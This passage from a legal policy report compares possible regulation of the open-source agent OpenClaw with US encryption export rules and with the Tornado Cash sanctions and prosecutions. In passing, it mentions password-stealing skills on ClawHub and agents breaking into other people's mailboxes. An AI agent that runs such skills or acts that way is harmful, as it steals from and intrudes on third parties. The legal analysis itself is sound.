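From 14 January 2000, under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), developers no longer needed a licence or a government review to export open-source encryption code. They only had to email the bureau a copy of the code or its web address by the time they first exported it. Later users did not have to notify anyone.

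The bureau also addressed the problem Zimmermann had faced, by providing that posting code where anyone could download it would not count as knowingly exporting it to a prohibited destination. Knowingly sending it to countries under sanctions, such as Iran or North Korea, remained illegal.

The government made this change by regulation, not by settling the lawsuits. The White House had announced the policy in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory on appeal. Fear of losing again in court may have contributed, but so may pressure from American companies that wanted to sell encryption abroad.

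In January 2011 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export bureau's successor, also removed object code from the export rules if it matched published source code. Visual Compliance's *publicly available mass market encryption software* quotes the agency's reasoning that anyone could download such software without restriction once it was public.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) dropped the email notice except for "non-standard cryptography". The bureau expected this to cut the number of notices by 80%.

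In its current rule, *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, the Bureau of Industry and Security still maintains that the United States controls encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it conveys. But the same rule leaves published source code outside the controls, apart from the remaining notice requirements.

### Comparing encryption with agents

An authority that tried to license the publication of OpenClaw would face the same two problems that regulators faced with encryption. People in many countries already have the code and may lawfully republish it. Programmers also read and discuss it, so under the reasoning in *Junger* the First Amendment would protect it. That protection matters because the foundation is American and Steinberger has moved to San Francisco, but authorities in Europe or China would face different constitutional rules.

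Skills are even closer to ordinary speech, because many are mostly instructions in English. Fletcher thought Bernstein's English instructions had, if anything, a stronger claim to protection than his code. But a person had to turn those instructions into a program, whereas an agent can follow a skill directly. Her example of spoken commands has largely come true. If text lost protection merely because a machine could act on it, the government could require a licence for almost any English sentence that an agent might obey. The government would do better to prosecute someone who uses such a sentence to steal passwords.

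Open-weight models are a harder case. Their parameters are long lists of numbers that nobody reads as an explanation, so they resemble object code more than source code. Neither appeals court decided whether such material is protected.

The comparison is weaker once somebody runs the software. PGP encrypted messages on the user's own computer without any outside service. OpenClaw usually depends on a paid model and acts on mailboxes, booking sites and other systems that belong to someone else. The owners of those systems can keep records, refuse automated requests or ask a person to confirm a payment. Even an agent that runs on an open-weight model at home needs those systems for much of its work.

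A rule on agents can also be useful with only partial compliance. Encryption export controls no longer helped an intelligence agency read a foreign target's messages once the target had one working copy of PGP. But a regulator concerned about careless deployers can do some good by getting half of them to close an exposed interface, even if the code stays available everywhere.

Agents can also harm people who never chose to use them, as happened to Shambaugh. This would help the government show a real harm under *Junger*. But the government would still have to show that banning publication of the code would reduce that harm, which is difficult when copies are already abroad. A rule requiring businesses to limit what their agents can access avoids most of this problem, because it does not stop anyone from publishing or reading the code.

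The notice system of 2000 would take little effort to copy. The bureau estimated that a notice would take a company about five minutes. A notice for OpenClaw itself would add almost nothing, since authorities already know where the code is. Notices might lead them to obscure forks, but anyone who writes a malicious one would be unlikely to send the email.

The protection for publishing code does not cover everything an author does. If an author runs a service or earns money from its use, prosecutors can try to base a case on that conduct, as they did with the developers of the cryptocurrency software Tornado Cash.

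## Acting against code and its developers: Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a free, open-source program that hides who is paying whom in cryptocurrency. In 2022 the United States put the program itself on a sanctions list. American prosecutors later charged two of its founders, and a Dutch court sentenced the third to prison. Zimmermann's case ended without charges, so these proceedings show much more about how far an authority can go against software with no accountable vendor and against the people who wrote it.

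### How the pools work

Ethereum is a network of computers that keep a shared public record of payments in a currency called ether. The record shows addresses instead of names, but anyone who learns that an address belongs to Alice can see every payment to or from it. Tornado Cash breaks this trail. Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev launched it in 2019 as a set of smart contracts, which are programs on the network that run automatically when someone sends them money or instructions.

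Suppose Alice wants to donate to a cause without showing the recipient how much she owns. She sends one ether to a contract that accepts only deposits of that size, and keeps a secret key. Later she uses the key to withdraw one ether to a new address. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) explains that if 1,000 people have each deposited one ether, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of linking the withdrawal to her. If she is the only depositor, she gets no privacy.

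The new address also needs ether to pay the network's fee, but sending it from her old address would link the two. An outside operator called a relayer can pay the fee and deduct it from the withdrawal, along with its own charge.

In 2020 the founders gave up their power over the pools. According to Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that made at least 20 of the contracts impossible to change. Since then nobody has been able to change a pool, close it or turn a depositor away. Other parts, including the register of relayers, could still be changed. People who hold a token called TORN can vote on some of these parts, and can receive a share of relayers' fees if they lock up their tokens.

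No company sells Tornado Cash or OpenClaw, and anyone can copy their code. But OpenClaw's maintainers can still repair the main copy, and every installation runs on a machine that somebody can switch off, whereas Tornado Cash's pools run on the whole Ethereum network.

A copy of Tornado Cash is also less useful than a fork of OpenClaw, which works well for its first user, because a new pool hides nobody until many people use it. Jerry Brito, who led the cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center, predicted that someone would adapt the code and release it under a new name, but said it would take time to attract money (Fortune, 2022).

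### Sanctions on a program

On 8 August 2022 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs sanctions for the US Treasury, added Tornado Cash to its list of blocked persons. Americans may not deal in a listed person's property without a licence. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) put the amount criminals had laundered through the program at more than $7 billion. The three thefts it named account for about $559 million of this, most of it stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group. The $7 billion figure seems to include all the money that had passed through the program, lawful or not.

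The listing covered the website, a donation address and 37 contracts, including the unalterable ones. It also affected people who had good reasons to use Tornado Cash. One American had donated to Ukraine through it because he feared that Russian hackers would trace a public payment to him. Another had started using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency to his home address. Americans with money in a pool now needed a licence to withdraw it. Since nobody can refuse a transfer on Ethereum, a stranger could put people in technical breach of the sanctions by sending them a few dollars from a pool.

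GitHub removed the code the same day and suspended the founders' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who used the code in his teaching, published a copy there with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had also defended youtube-dl. In September OFAC said that Americans could still read, copy and publish the code, as long as they did not use it for a prohibited transaction. GitHub then restored the project in read-only form, so people could study the code but its developers could not update it there.

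GitHub had therefore done more than OFAC required, which is understandable for a company that could face heavy penalties for doing too little. Researchers and developers lost access to the main copy of the code for about six weeks. The pools kept running because they do not depend on GitHub.

### Use before and after the sanctions

Brownworth and colleagues examined payments from January 2020 to December 2023 in a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. After the announcement, average weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. Overall, transactions fell by 72%, and the number of new addresses making deposits fell by about three quarters. The total market value of TORN tokens fell by about 60% within days.

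The researchers had no similar unsanctioned program to compare with Tornado Cash, and cryptocurrency markets were already doing badly in 2022. But activity dropped so suddenly that the sanctions very probably caused most of the decline. Tornado Cash's main websites went offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked payments involving the listed addresses. People could still use the pools without a website, but it took more skill.

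After a wave of withdrawals, however, the money in the pools built up again. The three ether pools for smaller deposits held more on average than before the sanctions, while the pool for 100-ether deposits held less. Brownworth and colleagues see this as a sign that Tornado Cash still worked as a privacy tool. The evidence is fairly weak, because the earlier average includes the months when the pools were first filling up, and some people may have left their money there because they were afraid to withdraw it.

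The study cannot show whether the people who left were law-abiding or criminal. The sanctions mainly bound Americans, and North Korean hackers were unlikely to obey them. Blockchain analysts saw the proceeds of a theft attributed to North Korea pass through the pools again in March 2024. More of the users who left were therefore probably law-abiding than criminal. Their departure still made laundering somewhat harder, because criminals hide their transactions among those of other users.

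### How far intermediaries complied

Tornado Cash still needs other businesses to process its payments. On Ethereum, companies called builders collect pending payments into blocks, and proposers choose which block to add to the public record. Either can leave out payments to and from Tornado Cash. Brownworth and colleagues studied 12 large builders, which together produced about 79% of blocks in their sample.

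For the first year of the sanctions, several large builders kept including Tornado Cash payments. On 17 August 2023 a federal judge in Texas upheld the sanctions. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including the payments. The timing suggests that the ruling persuaded companies that OFAC's announcement had not, perhaps because users had challenged OFAC's authority almost at once.

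This widespread compliance had surprisingly little effect on the payments. Nearly all of them now went through a single company, Titan Builder, which produced about 11% of blocks. The share of blocks containing a Tornado Cash payment fell only slightly, and the statistical evidence for even that fall is weak. An earlier study that Brownworth and colleagues cite found that the sanctions delayed such payments by seconds. Refusals by most model providers could likewise have little effect on OpenClaw if one large provider accepted its requests. But if an authority had also got Titan to comply, Tornado Cash would have been left with only a few small builders.

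Proposers did not change their behaviour. The two largest, with about 40% of blocks between them, accepted Tornado Cash payments throughout, while some others never did. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post by two of the researchers, reports that blocks with these payments earned 15% to 23% less in fees, so the large proposers did not accept them for the money. The post attributes their conduct to a belief in resisting censorship, but a company that had never changed its settings would have produced the same data.

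### The ruling in Van Loon

Six users of Tornado Cash, led by Joseph Van Loon, sued the Treasury. They lost at first, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order* (2023), the ruling to which the builders reacted. Judge Robert Pitman accepted that Tornado Cash was an organisation that OFAC could list, and that the contracts were its property. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed his decision. Judge Willett reasoned as follows:

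1. The sanctions law, which dates from 1977, lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Courts must decide for themselves what "property" means, because the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on such questions in 2024.
2. Property is something that a person can own. Ownership requires at least some control over the thing, and usually the right to keep others from using it.
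3. Nobody has any control over the unalterable pools or can keep anyone out of them. Even under the sanctions, North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.
4. The Treasury's own rules count contracts and services as property, but the pools are neither. A contract needs two parties, and there is nobody on the other side of a pool. A service involves human effort, whereas a pool is a tool that its users operate.
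5. The pools are therefore not property, and OFAC had no power to block them.

Pitman had compared the contracts to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. This answer is persuasive for the pools, but only because nobody can change them. The fourth step is less convincing, since Willett concedes that the pools provide a service and denies only that they are one.

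The ruling is narrow. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash is an organisation that OFAC can list, or whether it has an interest in the pools. It also did not protect contracts that someone can still change. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) describes the distinction between changeable and unchangeable contracts as critical. The users did not appeal the loss of their First Amendment claim, so the ruling adds nothing to the earlier cases on code as speech.

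The distinction gives developers an incentive to give up the power to repair a program, because doing so puts it beyond the reach of sanctions. This would leave OpenClaw's users without the frequent security fixes they need. Willett recognised that technology nobody controls can do harm, but thought it was up to Congress to update the law.

### The end of the sanctions

OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. The U.S. Department of the Treasury explained that sanctions in this area raised "novel legal and policy issues", as quoted by the law firm Steptoe (2025). In its *Notice* (2025), the department told Judge Pitman that the lawsuit was now moot, with nothing left to decide.

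The users still wanted a judgment. According to DL News, their lawyers argued that the Treasury had implied it might impose the sanctions again. They had some reason to worry, because the Treasury, as the law firm Paul Hastings points out, had stressed in its filings the questions that the appeals court left open. Keely (2025) reports in *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions* that at the end of April Pitman permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the old sanctions.

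One founder, Semenov, whom OFAC had listed personally in 2023, stayed on the list. When OFAC removed the program, it dropped one of its two grounds for listing him but kept the one concerning North Korea, according to OFAC (2025). The ruling about property does not help him because he was listed as a person. Sanctions on a named individual are therefore easier to defend than sanctions on code, but they do not affect the code.

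### The Dutch case against Pertsev

Dutch investigators arrested Pertsev in Amsterdam two days after the American sanctions. Prosecutors charged him with money laundering. On 14 May 2024, a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The court found that he had helped launder about $1.2 billion in stolen cryptocurrency between 2019 and 2022.

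Pertsev argued that he had written a privacy tool and could not control what other people did with it. The judges held the program's designers responsible for what it did automatically. They reasoned that if the founders had wanted to be able to act against abuse, they should have built in a way to do so. Pertsev knew that thieves were using the pools and kept working on the project, so in the court's view he had accepted the risk of laundering.

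The American and Dutch judges drew opposite conclusions from the founders' lack of control over the pools. In *Van Loon*, it put the pools out of OFAC's reach, while the Dutch court held it against Pertsev because he had helped bring it about. The decisions are compatible, since *Van Loon* concerned the meaning of property and the Dutch case concerned a person's guilt. But a developer who gives up control for legal safety might gain it in the United States and still go to prison in the Netherlands.

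The Dutch reasoning is troubling if it applies to any tool that criminals can misuse. It is easier to defend for Tornado Cash, because the program's purpose, concealing where money came from, is also a central part of money laundering. In February 2025, a court released Pertsev from custody with an electronic tag so that he could prepare his appeal.

### The American case against Storm

In August 2023 federal prosecutors in New York charged Storm and Semenov with three conspiracies: to launder money, to violate sanctions on North Korea, and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Storm, who lived in the United States, stood trial, but Semenov did not.

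Storm did not control the pools, so the prosecutors based their case on the founders' other involvement in Tornado Cash. Most people used it through a website that the founders had built and paid to keep online. The founders had also set up the relayer system and held large amounts of TORN, whose value depended on the program's popularity. In April 2022 they added a filter to the website to block addresses under sanctions. The prosecutors said the founders knew users could easily get round it. The defence described the filter as an attempt to obey the law, but it also showed that the founders could still change the website.

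Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to dismiss the charges, arguing that a money transmitter must control its customers' money. She refused in September 2024. In her view, the law did not require such control, and the government was prosecuting Storm for what he had done with the code, not for writing it.

On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the two more serious charges. Storm asked Failla to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the undecided charges. His verdict and Pertsev's both come from trial courts, so neither binds other judges.

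Prosecutors had already used the law on money transmitting against people whose services were easier to describe. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated a service that took in customers' bitcoin and paid out other bitcoin. Samourai Wallet is a closer comparison to Tornado Cash. Its developers never held their users' money, but they ran a server that organised each round of mixing and charged fees for it. They pleaded guilty in 2025 and received sentences of four and five years.

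### The Justice Department's statements of 2025

On 7 April 2025, while Storm's case was under way, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a memo that the Department of Justice would no longer pursue mixers and similar services for what their users did, or for unwitting breaches of regulations. The New York prosecutors then dropped the part of the money transmitting charge that concerned failure to register the business, but kept the part that accused Storm of moving money he knew to be criminal.

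On 21 August, two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's criminal division, told a cryptocurrency conference that "merely writing code, without ill intent, is not a crime". He said the department would not approve new charges of the kind on which the jury had convicted Storm if the software was truly decentralised and only automated payments between users, and if no third party had custody and control of their money. Prosecutors could still bring other charges against a developer who knowingly helped criminals.

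These statements give developers only limited protection. They are policy, which a later administration can reverse, and prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most federal crimes. The phrase "truly decentralised" is also open to argument. Storm's lawyers would say it describes Tornado Cash exactly, while the prosecutors would point to the website and the relayers as evidence that it doesn't.

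### Publishing code and running a service

Someone who publishes code acts once and leaves its use to others, while someone who runs a service keeps acting for its customers by paying for servers and processing requests. A service operator can also turn customers away. An operator who learns that a customer is a thief and continues to help may have the knowledge and intent that most serious crimes require. The Tornado Cash founders had both published code and run a service, so lawyers can describe them as authors of a free program or as managers of a business.

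Profit alone does not make someone a criminal. The author of an encryption textbook, for example, earns money from every reader, including any criminals. But a fee on each transaction shows that whoever collects it takes part in the transaction, and it gives them a reason to ignore signs of crime.

The charge that succeeded against Storm has no close equivalent for AI agents, because governments do not require a license to read email or rearrange calendars. To hold someone at OpenClaw responsible for a user's crime, a prosecutor would normally have to prove that the person took part in a conspiracy or intentionally helped. That is much harder to prove when the program has so many ordinary uses.

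A volunteer who fixes a fault in OpenClaw's Telegram adapter is therefore in very little legal danger. They do not control anyone's agent, do not know what it does, and receive no share of any proceeds. They would take on real risk only by knowingly helping with a crime, for instance by writing a function for someone who had said it was for emptying other people's bank accounts. The people who wrote the password-stealing skills on ClawHub also cannot claim to have merely published code, because the code's purpose was theft.

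The OpenClaw Foundation has more control than the Tornado Cash founders had over their pools, since it can change the main copy at any time. *Van Loon* would therefore give it little protection, although a sanctions law aimed at foreign property is an odd one to use against an American charity anyway. The foundation cannot see or stop an agent on someone's laptop, and declining to make sandboxing the default is very different from intending a crime. A prosecutor following the Dutch court's reasoning might argue that the foundation had knowingly released a dangerous design without safeguards. The foundation could cite its security work and the many safeguards users can switch on, whereas Pertsev had helped to make intervention in the pools impossible.

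ClawHub is closer to a service, because whoever runs it can remove any skill within minutes. The operator is unlikely to commit a crime by failing to notice one malicious skill among thousands. But if the police sent the operator proof that a skill was stealing passwords and it knowingly kept the skill available, its risk of criminal liability would be much higher, and higher still if it took a commission on each installation. Scanning skills and removing bad ones would therefore help the operator defend itself in court as well as protect users, although prosecutors may use a weak safeguard as evidence against the person who built it, as they did with Storm's filter.

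A company that sells a hosted version, such as Kilo, runs the agent on its own machines, bills the customer and can suspend the account. If it learned that a customer's agent was breaking into other people's mailboxes and kept collecting the monthly fee, a prosecutor would not need a new legal theory about code to charge it. The software's free availability would be no defence, because the company would be answering for the service it provided.
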